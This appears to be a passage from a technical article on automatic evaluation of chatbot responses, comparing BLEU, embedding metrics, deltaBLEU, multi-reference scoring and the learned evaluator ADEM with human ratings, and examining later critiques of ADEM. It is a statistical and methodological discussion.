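An invented example shows how a marker can inflate BLEU-2. If the reference is "i have no idea" and the response is "i like it too", one of the response's four words matches and none of its word pairs do, so BLEU-2 is 0 without smoothing. If both texts begin with the same marker, two of the response's five items match, and so does one of its four pairs, the marker followed by "i". BLEU-2 is now √(2/5 × 1/4), or 0.32, although the replies themselves are no more alike.

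Lowe and colleagues conclude that the word-overlap metrics had relied heavily on such pairs. They don't explain why these accidental matches went along with higher human ratings, but response length may be part of the reason. One guaranteed match raises the score of a short response more than that of a long one, and they observe that people tend to rate short responses higher because these are often generic enough to suit many contexts.

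The recalculation left out METEOR, whose original correlation was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and all three embedding scores. A marker present in both texts could also raise an embedding score, but only if the embeddings included a vector for it. The recalculation therefore neither confirms nor refutes the embedding results on Twitter.

### Would more responses have helped?

The first objection to the study is its small sample of 100 responses per source, but word-overlap metrics correlated even less with human ratings in a larger Twitter sample. Lowe and colleagues collected crowdworkers' ratings of 4,104 new Twitter responses from similar sources. The Spearman correlations were 0.039 for BLEU-2, 0.051 for BLEU-4, 0.062 for ROUGE and 0.021 for METEOR. With this many responses, the confidence interval for BLEU-2 is only 0.01 to 0.07, so its correlation is statistically significant but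 too weak to be useful in practice.

These ratings were noisier because each response got only one rating, but noise can't explain such a low correlation. If the raters' median kappa of 0.63 roughly indicates their reliability, correcting for noise would raise BLEU-2's correlation only from 0.039 to about 0.05 (0.039/√0.63).

The best check on the embedding scores comes from a study of different conversations. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) used 500 responses to contexts from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. With one reference, vector extrema had a Spearman correlation of 0.19 with human ratings, close to the 2016 figure, and greedy matching had 0.13. Embedding average, the best of the three in 2016, had only 0.03. BLEU-2 had 0.025, which fits the reanalysis much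 better than the original result.

### Scoring many responses at once

A more serious objection is that BLEU was never meant for single sentences. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, point out that good sentence-level correlation with human ratings is hard to get even in translation, where many metrics have ranked single sentences no better than chance. They cite work by Philipp Koehn suggesting that BLEU is unreliable on test sets of fewer than 600 sentences. They also report that in dialogue, the Spearman correlation of both BLEU and a variant called deltaBLEU with human ratings rises from about 0.1 on single responses to nearly 0.5 on blocks of 100.

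The figures come from *ΔBLEU* (2015), by Galley, Brockett and colleagues, who designed the variant to use several references of unequal quality. A Twitter message normally has one recorded reply, so they searched 29 million exchanges for similar messages and replies and took up to 15 further replies for each test message. They also added the message itself as a candidate, as if the system had repeated it. Five crowdworkers rated how well each candidate suited the original conversation, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights between −1 and 1. The retrieved reply "the weather in russia is very cool" got a weight of −0.7 as a response to "aww, i can imagine their disappointment".

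DeltaBLEU changes the precision p_n. Each matching n-gram earns the weight of the best reference that contains it, and this weight can be negative. The denominator gives every n-gram in the response the highest weight of any reference to that message:

p_n = Σ (weight of the best reference containing the n-gram) / Σ (highest reference weight)

DeltaBLEU adjusts for repeated words in the same way as BLEU, so this example leaves that step out. Suppose the response is "nice weather", "nice" occurs only in a reference with weight 0.8, and "weather" only in one with weight −0.7. BLEU counts both words as matches and gives a single-word precision (p_1) of 1. DeltaBLEU gives (0.8 − 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.8), or about 0.06. If all the weights are 1, the two metrics are identical.

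To test it, the researchers collected about 126,000 ratings of responses from seven systems to 2,114 messages. They took two systems at a time, computed the difference in their average human ratings over 100 responses, and compared this with the difference in their metric scores. The Spearman correlations, using n-grams of up to two words, were:

| References | BLEU | DeltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.26 | 0.28 |
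| Those with a weight of 0.6 or more | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The correlation of nearly 0.5 was for deltaBLEU with all its rated references. Ordinary BLEU with one reference reached only 0.26, even in blocks of 100 and with original replies that the researchers had chosen for their high ratings. Averaging sentence-level BLEU over the same blocks gave 0.265, so the improvement came from the larger number of responses rather than from computing BLEU over a whole block.

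Rated references helped more, but they are expensive. Collecting five ratings for each of 16 candidates per message takes about 170,000 ratings for 2,114 messages. Developers can reuse these ratings for every new system, but a new set of conversations needs new ones. Liu and colleagues thought collecting them was often infeasible.

Averaging over 100 responses helps a little, and averaging over everything a system says might help a lot, but the evidence for this in dialogue is poor. Across the four sources in their new data, Lowe and colleagues found a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4. With only four data points, these estimates are very imprecise, and the 95% Fisher interval for BLEU-2 is −0.93 to 0.98.

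In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) compared metrics with unusually reliable human ratings of ten chatbots. Crowdworkers chatted with each system before rating it, and when the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the two sets of system averages had a correlation of 0.969. Every word-overlap metric correlated negatively with these averages, so the chatbots that people rated lower tended to get higher scores. The correlations were −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L, −0.71 for BLEU-1 and −0.32 for METEOR.

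This is likely because the top-rated systems picked varied, human-written replies from a list, while the lowest-rated ones generated safe, common phrases that share more words with an average reference. The result is limited because the ten chatbots were five designs, each with and without a written personality, and because the researchers computed the metrics on a standard test set instead of the conversations that people rated. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that BLEU works for dialogue once the test set is large enough.

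### Several references per context

The cinema example suggests a different remedy. If one reference accepts the invitation to a movie and another declines it, a sensible reply of either kind has something to match. Gupta and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write four more replies to each context in the DailyDialog test set, and scored each response against whichever reference it matched best. They then compared the scores with human ratings of 500 responses, five for each of 100 contexts. These are the Spearman correlations:

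| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

With the new references, every metric improved, and the word-overlap metrics went from nearly useless to weak. In one context, a customer asks for the check and the model replies, "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you." The reply's BLEU-2 score was 0.03 with the original reference, "ok, how was everything ?", and 0.33 with the new references, which include "i 'll be right back with it".

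Extra references also stopped BLEU-2 from ranking human replies below those of neural models. With one reference, human replies scored 0.051, below HRED (0.060) and another neural model (0.066). With several, human replies scored 0.164 and the best model scored 0.106. Gupta and colleagues write that multiple references consistently put people first, but in their own figures a basic neural model still scored slightly above people on vector extrema and greedy matching.

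More references are unlikely to improve the metrics much further. The correlations rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight. Even the best of the metrics levelled off far below the agreement between groups of people in 2016, which suggests that a lack of references is not the only reason they fail.

Using several references also helps on an easier test, telling suitable replies from random ones. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) reports this experiment on DailyDialog++, a dataset with five suitable replies per context. Going from one reference to four raised BLEU-2's correlation with the correct label from 0.22 to 0.40 and its accuracy from 58% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Embedding average's correlation rose only from 0.23 to 0.25. DeltaBLEU, with random replies as its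 negative references, reached only 0.29, below plain BLEU-2. All its good references had a weight of 1 and all its bad ones −1, so it lacked the graded human judgments that had helped it on Twitter.

The references have to be good, and the way of combining them matters. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *REAM#* on 500 posts from Chinese social media, each with 14 rated responses. Adding up to ten high-quality references steadily raised the correlation with human ratings for BERTScore and for a version of BLEU that uses only the best-matching reference. Standard BLEU, which pools the n-grams of all references, did not improve, although pooling had worked well on DailyDialog++. When the researchers instead added replies to unrelated posts, the correlations fell. Dull references are harmful too, because if "I don't know" is among them, a system that gives that reply gets a high score.

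Good references have recently become much cheaper because language models can write them. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. BLEU with five model-written references agreed with the users' choices 74.2% of the time, only a few points behind large models trained to predict such choices. Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choices 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU agreed with users only 60.9% of the time.

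This is much better than BLEU's best results on chitchat, but most of these prompts are requests to an assistant, and good answers to a request often overlap. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English, so any good answer would contain "6.1" and text in both languages. Good answers to a chitchat question such as "what do you want to do tonight?" may have no words in common.

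## ADEM, a model trained to predict human ratings

BLEU and the embedding scores use formulas that aren't fitted to human ratings of dialogue. In 2017, Lowe and colleagues collected ratings of Twitter responses and trained a neural network, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), to predict them. On responses held back from training, ADEM agreed with human ratings far better than BLEU did, although the agreement was still moderate. The researchers also concluded, on much weaker evidence, that ADEM ranks whole systems almost as people do and can often score systems it wasn't trained on.

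ADEM compares a response with a reference, but unlike BLEU and the embedding scores, it also uses the context, so the same response can get different scores in different conversations.

### Turning a conversation into a vector

ADEM's encoder consists of two recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector, called the hidden state, that summarises what it has read so far. At each step t it combines the previous hidden state with the new item x_t:

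h_t = f(W_hh h_(t−1) + W_ih x_t)

The two W matrices are learned, and f is a function such as tanh. ADEM uses an LSTM, a refinement that also learns how much to update the state at each step. The lower network reads the words of one utterance and outputs a vector for it. The upper network reads the utterance vectors in order, and its last hidden state represents the whole conversation. This two-level design comes from HRED, the dialogue model that generated some of the responses in the 2016 study. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015) describes the design in detail.

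A few thousand ratings are too few to train such an encoder from scratch, so Lowe and colleagues first trained it on unrated Twitter conversations. They attached a third network, a decoder, and trained the combined model to predict the next utterance. After this training, they kept only the encoder for ADEM.

The combined model is VHRED, a version of HRED introduced in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2016). HRED makes random choices only when it picks individual words, which Serban and colleagues blame for its trouble producing meaningful replies. VHRED first draws a random vector for the whole turn, which can determine things like topic or mood, and then picks the words. VHRED answered "what's poppin in toronto homie" with "nothing much. just chillin. what's good with you?", while HRED answered "something!!!!!!".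 Serban and colleagues trained their Twitter models on about 749,000 conversations, roughly 260 times the number of ratings ADEM had for training.

ADEM encodes the context, the reference and the response separately as the vectors c, r and r̂. The encoder gives similar vectors to contexts that tend to lead to similar next utterances, so a good reply's vector may not resemble its context's. For example, "Let's see a movie" is a good reply to "What do you want to do tonight?", but people would answer the two differently. Multiplying the vectors together without further training gave scores with a Spearman correlation of −0.09 with human ratings.

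Lowe and colleagues reduced each vector from 2,000 entries to 50, the size that worked best in their experiments. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The reduction may have helped because the next step fits two square matrices using only 2,872 rated responses. The matrices have 5,000 entries in total after the reduction and would have had 8 million without it.

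### The score and a worked example

ADEM's score is

score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

ADEM uses the matrix M to compare the context with the response, and N to compare the reference with the response. Both start as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so cᵀMr̂ is initially the dot product c · r̂. The constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5.

Take two-number vectors with c = (2, 1) and r = (1, 2), and let α = −3 and β = 3. With M and N as identity matrices, three possible responses score as follows:

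| Response vector | c · r̂ | r · r̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | (5 + 4 + 3)/3 = 4 |
| B = (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | (−1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1 |
| C = (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2 |

Unlike cosine similarity, ADEM doesn't divide by the lengths of the vectors, so doubling C to (2, 0) raises its score from 2 to 3 although its direction is the same. The formula itself also doesn't keep scores between 1 and 5, since a response at (3, 3) would score 7.

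M is useful because it can match one entry of the context vector with a different entry of the response vector. For example, if the first entry is large for questions and the second is large for answers, a question could have the vector (1, 0) and a good answer (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, but if M swaps the two entries, cᵀMr̂ is 1, and answers score higher than further questions. Real entries don't have such clear meanings, but training can still find useful pairings.

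### Fitting the two matrices to human ratings

The training adjusts only M and N. The encoder stays as VHRED left it. The quantity to minimise is

L = Σ (score_i − human_i)² + γ‖θ‖

where the sum runs over the rated responses, θ stands for all the entries of M and N, and the last term penalises large entries. Such a penalty discourages the model from memorising the training data. In the best version γ was 0.075.

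Suppose a person gave response C in the example above a 5, while ADEM gave it a 2, so the error is −3. Leaving out the penalty, one training step changes each entry of M by −2 × step size × error × (the matching entry of c) × (the matching entry of r̂) / β. It changes N the same way, with r in place of c. With a step size of 0.1, the first columns of M and N change from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.4), and the second columns stay the same. C's new score is (3 + 2 + 3)/3, or 2.67, which is closer to 5.

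The same step raises A's score from 4 to 5.33 and lowers B's from 1 to 0.33. If people had rated A and B at 4 and 1, both scores would now be less accurate, and later steps would partly undo the change. ADEM uses the same matrices for every conversation, so their final values are a compromise across all the training data.

### The 4,104 rated responses

The data come from two rounds of crowdsourcing. In one, workers continued Twitter conversations, writing about 2,000 new replies. They were asked for longer replies, to avoid one-word answers. In the other, workers rated the overall quality of human and machine responses from 1 to 5. Each worker saw 50 contexts with four responses apiece.

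The final dataset has 4,104 responses to 1,026 contexts. The responses come from four of the five sources in the 2016 study: TF-IDF retrieval, the Dual Encoder, HRED and people. The researchers used 2,872 responses for training, 616 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 616 for testing. No context appears in more than one of these sets.

Each response has only one rating, because the researchers wanted as many rated responses as their budget allowed. They also gave every worker the same five contexts to measure agreement. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or had a kappa below 0.2.

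They had hoped to collect more than an overall score. But the raters agreed much less on other questions:

| Question | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.63 |
| Topicality | 0.57 |
| Informativeness | 0.31 |
| Background knowledge needed | 0.05 |

Raters agreed reasonably well on topicality, but it added little because its ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with overall quality. Informativeness might have added more, since it could separate a specific reply from a stock phrase, but raters didn't agree on it well enough. Lowe and colleagues therefore kept only the overall score. The wording of the question made a large difference to agreement. Kappa was 0.12 when a pilot survey asked how specific a response was to its context, and rose to 0.31 when the question was how common the response was. The 2024 survey *Unstructured Text Enhanced Open-domain Dialogue System* still lists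 the lack of a standard definition of an interesting response among the obstacles to training evaluators.

Other researchers can run ADEM but can't retrain it on the original ratings. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues provide the trained weights on their code page and explain there that the project's ethics policy prevents them from releasing the human data.

### Response length and a puzzling correlation

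Lowe and colleagues believed that raters preferred short responses, and worried that ADEM would learn this preference. As evidence of the preference, they cited Serban and colleagues and a Pearson correlation of 0.27 between response length and human score on the test set.

The positive sign doesn't fit, because a correlation of +0.27 would mean that people gave longer responses higher ratings. Lowe and colleagues give the same figure in the conference proceedings. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, because Ryan Lowe later wrote on the site ML Retrospectives that early versions of ADEM did very well by giving high scores to shorter responses. He attributed this to crowdworkers having written the shortest acceptable replies they could. An appendix to the paper does describe human ratings as roughly independent of length, but its figures compare responses close to the reference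 in length with responses further from it, so they don't show whether shorter responses get higher ratings.

Word count alone predicted the human ratings better than BLEU-2, whose Pearson correlation with them on the test set was 0.12. This is true whether the correlation between length and ratings was positive or negative.

To stop ADEM from using this shortcut, the researchers grouped the training responses by length and rating, and sampled more often from the groups with few responses. For example, if short responses with a rating of 5 outnumber long ones three to one, they can sample each long one three times as often. Length then no longer predicts the rating in the training data. ADEM may still rely on length, since oversampling repeats the same few long responses instead of adding new ones.

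### Results on the test set

These are the correlations with human ratings on the 616 test responses:

| Metric | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.120 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| ROUGE | 0.096 | 0.147 |
| ADEM with tweet2vec vectors | 0.280 | 0.287 |
| ADEM, reference only | 0.352 | 0.360 |
| ADEM, context only | 0.366 | 0.363 |
| ADEM | 0.428 | 0.436 |

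ADEM's advantage over the word-overlap metrics is too large to be sampling error. By Fisher's formula, the 95% interval for its Spearman correlation is 0.36 to 0.49, compared with −0.03 to 0.13 for BLEU-2. Still, ADEM's Pearson correlation of 0.436 leaves 81% of the variation in ratings unexplained. Part of this unexplained variation is noise in the ratings, and the same rough correction for noise as for BLEU-2 would raise ADEM's Spearman correlation to about 0.54 (0.428/√0.63).

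Pre-training on conversations helped. Tweet2vec is an existing encoder trained to predict the hashtags of tweets. When its vectors replaced VHRED's, and M and N were trained in the same way, the Spearman correlation was only 0.280.

The context-only version drops the reference term from the formula, which makes it an unreferenced metric. Lowe and colleagues expected comparing a response with a known good reply to be much easier than judging it from the context alone. On the test set, however, the context-only version did about as well as the reference-only version. On the validation set, the reference-only version had the higher Spearman correlation, 0.404 to 0.338. The value of combining the two is also uncertain, since the full model's correlation on the validation set was 0.410, barely above the reference-only version's.

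Training ADEM on more ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped much. In a separate experiment, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.245 with a tenth of the training data, 0.400 with half and 0.414 with all of it. ADEM was fast enough for routine use, scoring the whole test set in under three minutes on a graphics processor.

### Which responses ADEM got right

People gave 237 of the test responses a 4 or 5. After rescaling the metrics to the same average and spread as the human scores, Lowe and colleagues found that BLEU-2 and ROUGE both scored 146 of these good responses below 2. ADEM scored 60 of the 146 above 4. In one such case, the response to "send him this. he'll thank you" was "i will do". ADEM and the human rater both gave it a 5, although it shares no words with the reference response, "you are too kind for words".

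ADEM's high scores for good responses that other metrics missed may reflect a preference for short responses rather than an ability that word-overlap metrics lack. In the paper's random samples, the three good responses that only ADEM scored highly have three or four words each. The three responses that ADEM scored highly but people scored low have two to five words. For example, ADEM gave "king james" a 5 as a reply to a remark about college relationships. The three good responses that ADEM scored below 2 are all longer, the shortest being "thanks let me see if this one works :p". Lowe and colleagues also suggest that ADEM gave some responses undeserved high scores because they were short.

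Nine examples are weak evidence, and the way they were selected may exaggerate the pattern. The good responses that ADEM missed had to score well on BLEU-2 or ROUGE, which is hard for a response of two or three words, so short responses were unlikely to be among them. The examples also can't show whether ADEM scored "i will do" highly because it suits its context or only because it is short and agreeable.

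### The system-level correlation of 0.954

Lowe and colleagues also averaged the scores for each of the four sources of responses. People rated responses from TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder low, those from HRED higher and those from other people highest. ADEM produced almost the same ranking, with a Pearson correlation of 0.954. They conclude that ADEM correlates well with human ratings at both the system and response levels.

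The correlation of 0.954 comes from only four systems, which is too few to support this claim. Fisher's formula converts 0.954 to z = 1.87, with a standard error of 1/√(4 − 3), or 1. The 95% interval for z is −0.09 to 3.83, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.09 and 0.999. The result is borderline, since this interval just includes zero while the paper's p-value of 0.046 is just inside the usual limit for significance. They disagree because Fisher's formula is an approximation that is poor for so few points. A metric that ordered four systems at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24.

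Summarisation researchers have the same problem. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's correlation with human ratings on a standard set of rated summaries. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) explains that the right interval depends on how the metric will be used. If it will only compare the systems already tested, the interval needs to account only for how the correlation would change with other inputs. If it will be used on new systems, the interval must also account for how the correlation would change with other systems, and ADEM's result is based on only four.

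Another problem, which a better interval wouldn't fix, is that ADEM's training data included ratings of responses from the same four sources. If ADEM learned to recognise the style of a source, it could give human replies high scores and TF-IDF replies low ones without judging whether each reply suited its context. Its four averages would then line up with the human averages, but this wouldn't show whether ADEM could score a fifth system accurately.

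### Responses from a source left out of training

A developer normally wants to score a new system, so Lowe and colleagues ran a test for this case. They trained ADEM four times, each time without the responses from one source, and then measured its correlation with human ratings on that source's test responses. They also measured it on the whole test set. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Source left out of training | Whole test set | Left-out source only |
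|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.406 | 0.186 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.364 | 0.026 |
| HRED | 0.393 | 0.151 |
| People | 0.292 | 0.216 |
| Average | 0.364 | 0.145 |

ADEM's correlation with human ratings was significant for only two of the response sources, TF-IDF and people. The researchers write that ADEM generalises to every source except the Dual Encoder, which somewhat overstates the result, because the correlation for HRED was not significant either (p = 0.06). Each source has only about 154 test responses, so the individual figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.18 for the Dual Encoder and 0.03 to 0.33 for TF-IDF. The average correlation across sources is 0.145, about a third of the headline figure of 0.428.

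Lowe and colleagues point out that the correlations on the whole test set held up well when they removed a whole source of responses from the training data. The average correlation was 0.364, close to the 0.378 they got by removing a random quarter of the data instead. But three quarters of the responses in that comparison come from sources that ADEM did see in training, so it is weak evidence about how ADEM would perform on new systems.

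The drop from 0.428 to 0.145 has two possible explanations. ADEM may have learned features of particular sources that don't carry over to others, or the task may simply be harder within one source, because the large differences between human replies and poor retrieved ones are gone. Telling these apart would require the correlation within each source for the version trained on all four, which the paper doesn't report. Either explanation suggests that ADEM would be of little help to a developer choosing the better of two replies by the same new chatbot. ADEM might still rank a new system correctly by its average score, but Lowe and colleagues did not test this.

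### Generic replies and cautious scores

Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that people want more from a chatbot than appropriate replies. Raters often reward generic replies, and a model trained to predict their ratings will do the same. A developer who used ADEM to choose between systems could end up with a chatbot whose replies are acceptable but uninteresting. The researchers suggest removing information about length from the vectors, or combining ADEM with adversarial evaluation, in which a classifier tries to tell machine responses from human ones. They expect the classifier to easily detect a system that keeps giving generic replies. They leave testing ADEM outside Twitter to future work.

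The other weakness they describe is that ADEM gives very high or very low scores too rarely. They attribute this to the squared error used in training. Suppose that, given the evidence, a person is equally likely to rate a response 1 or 5. Predicting 3 gives a squared error of 4 either way, while predicting 5 gives 0 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 8. Predicting 3 therefore has the lower average error, although no rater would choose that score in this case.

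One of the paper's examples shows the effect. Someone asks whether they are out of "twitter jail" yet, and the four responses have these scores:

| Response | Human | ADEM |
|---|---|---|
| did you tweet too much? | 5 | 3.19 |
| good to see another mac user in the leadership ranks | 4 | 2.78 |
| i'm not sure if i'm going to be able to get it. | 3 | 2.65 |
| awww poor baby hope u get to feeling better soon… | 2 | 2.17 |

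ADEM's scores span one point where the human rater's span three, but they put the responses in the same order. This compression doesn't lower a Spearman correlation, and if it is even, it doesn't lower a Pearson correlation either. It matters more when someone reads a single score as a grade, since ADEM can give an excellent reply a 3.2. The example also makes ADEM look better than a random one would, because Lowe later wrote that the team had hand-picked the examples in this table and had looked for scores outside the common range of 2 to 3.

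A narrow range of scores is a serious fault if good and bad responses score the same. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) later found that ADEM's scores stayed close to 2.75 even when they reversed the words of a good response.

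## What later tests of ADEM found

Lowe and colleagues reported results for ADEM, a model trained to predict human ratings, only on Twitter responses from their own collection. ADEM did badly in nearly every later test. Sai and colleagues found that it scored scrambled replies as highly as intact ones. On conversations from other collections, its scores had little or no correlation with human ratings, and Lowe himself later advised against using it. But Sai and colleagues' explanation for ADEM's tightly clustered scores is wrong, and some clustering is normal in a model that predicts noisy ratings.

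### Scrambled, stripped and generic replies

Sai and colleagues took their test replies from a Microsoft collection of three-turn Twitter conversations. *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015) explains where it came from. Three crowdworkers rated each of about 33,000 candidate conversations, and the researchers kept the 4,232 with an average of 4 or more out of 5. Sai and colleagues altered the human replies in various ways, had ADEM score the results, and compared them with the scores of the unaltered replies:

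| Response | Average ADEM score | Correlation with the original's score | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | | |
| Words reversed | 2.75 | 0.52 | 48.66% |
| Words shuffled | 2.73 | 0.68 | 47.02% |
| Some words repeated at random | 2.70 | 0.91 | 37.57% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 0.29 | 50.64% |
| Nouns, pronouns and verbs only | 2.80 | 0.52 | 56.71% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 0.55 | 64.41% |
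| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 0.34 | 86.93% |

The original replies' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.34, so about 72% of them were between 2.41 and 3.09.

ADEM is sensitive to word order, even though reversing the words in each reply did not change the average score. If it ignored word order, each reversed reply would get the same score as the original, and the correlation between the two sets of scores would be 1 instead of 0.52. Reversal changed individual scores a good deal, but it raised them about as often as it lowered them.

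For a few of the alterations, Sai and colleagues asked people to rate 150 of the altered replies. People hardly minded missing punctuation, rating those replies 4.83 on average, but ADEM's scores changed much more than this would justify. The correlation of 0.55 implies that the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.31, nearly as large as the spread of scores among the original replies. People gave replies cut down to nouns, pronouns and verbs an average of only 2.78, although every original had averaged at least 4. ADEM scored these cut-down replies slightly above the originals.

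Replies that simply repeated the context scored 3.03 on average, also higher than the human replies. This may be because one of the two terms in ADEM's formula compares the response with the context, using a matrix that starts out giving similar vectors higher scores, and a copy of the context is very similar to it.

ADEM scored the stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" above the human reply in 86.93% of conversations, so a chatbot that said nothing else would usually outscore people. Not every stock phrase scored this well. "I will do", which ADEM had rated as highly as a person did in one of Lowe and colleagues' examples, averaged 2.69 across the Microsoft conversations, and "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaged 2.65. ADEM's high score for "I will do" in that example therefore probably depended partly on the conversation, not just on the phrase being short and agreeable.

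Sai and colleagues also had people rate 250 replies selected for their high ADEM scores. The average human rating was 1.9. In one conversation, a speaker mentions getting over a cold. People gave the reply "Colds are no good, hope it clears away soon" a 5, and ADEM gave it a 2.9. A reply offering an autographed copy of something got a 1 from people and a 3.9 from ADEM.

### Does a linear formula force scores together?

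Sai and colleagues blame the clustering on ADEM's formula. Once the context and reference are fixed, the score depends on the response vector r̂ in a simple way:

score = a · r̂ − b

Here a is a vector computed from the context, the reference and the two learned matrices, and b is a constant. The score is linear, so equal steps in the same direction always change it by equal amounts.

Their argument considers two responses whose vectors are a distance D apart and whose scores are s₁ and s₂. Moving a small distance Δ from the first vector towards the second changes the score by

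(Δ / D) × (s₂ − s₁)

Sai and colleagues reason that a model can give varied scores to nearby vectors by making D very small, because D is in the denominator. Training would then move all the response vectors closer together, and the scores would cluster.

The score is linear, so halving the distance between two vectors along the same line also halves the difference between their scores. The ratio (s₂ − s₁)/D stays the same, so moving the vectors together doesn't help the model. The mistake is to treat s₂ − s₁ as fixed while D shrinks.

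ADEM's training couldn't have changed the encoder's vectors, because Lowe and colleagues had frozen the encoder and used the human ratings to train only the two matrices. Those matrices can produce any spread of scores. Multiplying both by ten makes every difference between two responses to the same context ten times as large, and adjusting the constant α re-centres the scores.

As further evidence, Sai and colleagues measured the conicity of the vectors for 200,000 Twitter responses and got 0.59. *Rotate2Think* (2026) defines conicity as the average cosine similarity between each vector in a set and the set's mean. A value near 1 means the vectors form a narrow cone, but 0.59 is the cosine of about 54 degrees, which is a wide cone, so ADEM had plenty of variation to use. If all the vectors had length 1, the mean vector would have length 0.59, and 1 − 0.59², or 65%, of their total squared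 length would be variation around the mean. Sai and colleagues cite earlier work that found high conicity in models that multiply vectors together, but that work was about knowledge graphs, where training typically shapes the vectors themselves.

Linearity does limit ADEM in other ways. If a response's vector lies halfway between those of two good responses, its score must be halfway between theirs, even if the response is nonsense. Sai and colleagues also correctly point this out, but they don't show how often the vectors of bad responses lie between those of good ones.

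A linear score also keeps rising in one direction instead of peaking, so an exact copy of the reference won't necessarily score highest. In one example, someone asks "do you want to watch a movie today?" and the reference is "will it rain tonight?" Repeating the reference scored 2.22, the lowest of six responses, while "? tonight rain it will" scored highest at 2.70.

### Why predictions of noisy ratings shrink towards the average

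A better explanation for much of the clustering is the one that Lowe and colleagues gave, that training on squared error rewards cautious predictions.

Suppose a model can sort responses into only two groups of equal size. In the better group, people rate half the responses 5 and half 3. In the worse group, they rate half 3 and half 1. The best predictions are the two groups' averages, 4 and 2. Even these predictions vary less than the human ratings, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 1.41.

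The general rule applies to any calibrated model, meaning one for which responses with a score of f have an average human rating of f. The covariance of its scores with the ratings equals the variance of the scores, so the Pearson correlation is

r = variance of scores / (SD of scores × SD of ratings) = SD of scores / SD of ratings

and therefore

SD of scores = r × SD of ratings

In the example, r is 0.71, and 0.71 × 1.41 gives 1.

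ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with human ratings on its test set. If people had used all five grades equally often, their ratings would have a standard deviation of 1.41, and a calibrated ADEM's scores would have a standard deviation of 0.62. So even a perfectly trained model with this correlation would score most responses within about 0.6 of the average.

The same reasoning shows that Sai and colleagues expected too much when they set the ideal score for the human replies at 5. For a calibrated model, and assuming a straight-line relation, the average score of responses that people rated y is

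average rating + r² × (y − average rating)

The average human rating in ADEM's test set was about 2.68, and the r² between ADEM's scores and the human ratings was 0.19. ADEM's scores should then average about 2.9 for responses that people rated 4, and about 3.1 for those rated 5. The 2.75 that ADEM gave the Microsoft replies is only a little lower. It is also well above ADEM's average of about 2.04 for the mix of good and bad responses in its own test set, although the two sets of conversations may differ in other ways.

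Shrinkage probably doesn't explain all of the clustering. The Microsoft collection contains only replies that people liked, but this narrows the expected spread only slightly. For responses with the same human rating, the expected standard deviation is about 0.62 × √(1 − 0.19), or 0.55, whereas Sai and colleagues found 0.34. ADEM's training also penalised large matrix entries, which would compress the scores further. ADEM was not well calibrated even on its own test set, where its average score was 0.6 below the human average.

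### Which of the stress tests still count against ADEM

The average of 2.75 and the narrow spread are weak evidence against ADEM. People had approved all the original replies, so even a perfect evaluator would have given them scores close to one another, though higher than ADEM's. These replies also can't show whether ADEM separates good replies from ordinary bad ones. Sai and colleagues did test replies from a deliberately undertrained chatbot, which averaged 2.64, slightly below the human replies. They assumed the chatbot's replies deserved a 1 but didn't have people rate them.

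The comparisons between an original reply and a worse version of it do count against ADEM, including those with reversed replies, fragments and copies of the context, which ADEM failed. Shrinkage makes score differences smaller but doesn't reverse them, so a calibrated evaluator that could detect a scrambled reply would still score it below the original. Using only well-liked originals makes the comparison more reliable, because nearly any serious damage should lower the score.

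Scrambled replies matter less in practice than the other failures, because chatbots rarely produce them and ADEM saw none in training. The reply "Fantastic! how are you?" is more worrying, because a chatbot could easily learn to say it, and would if developers used ADEM's scores as a reward.

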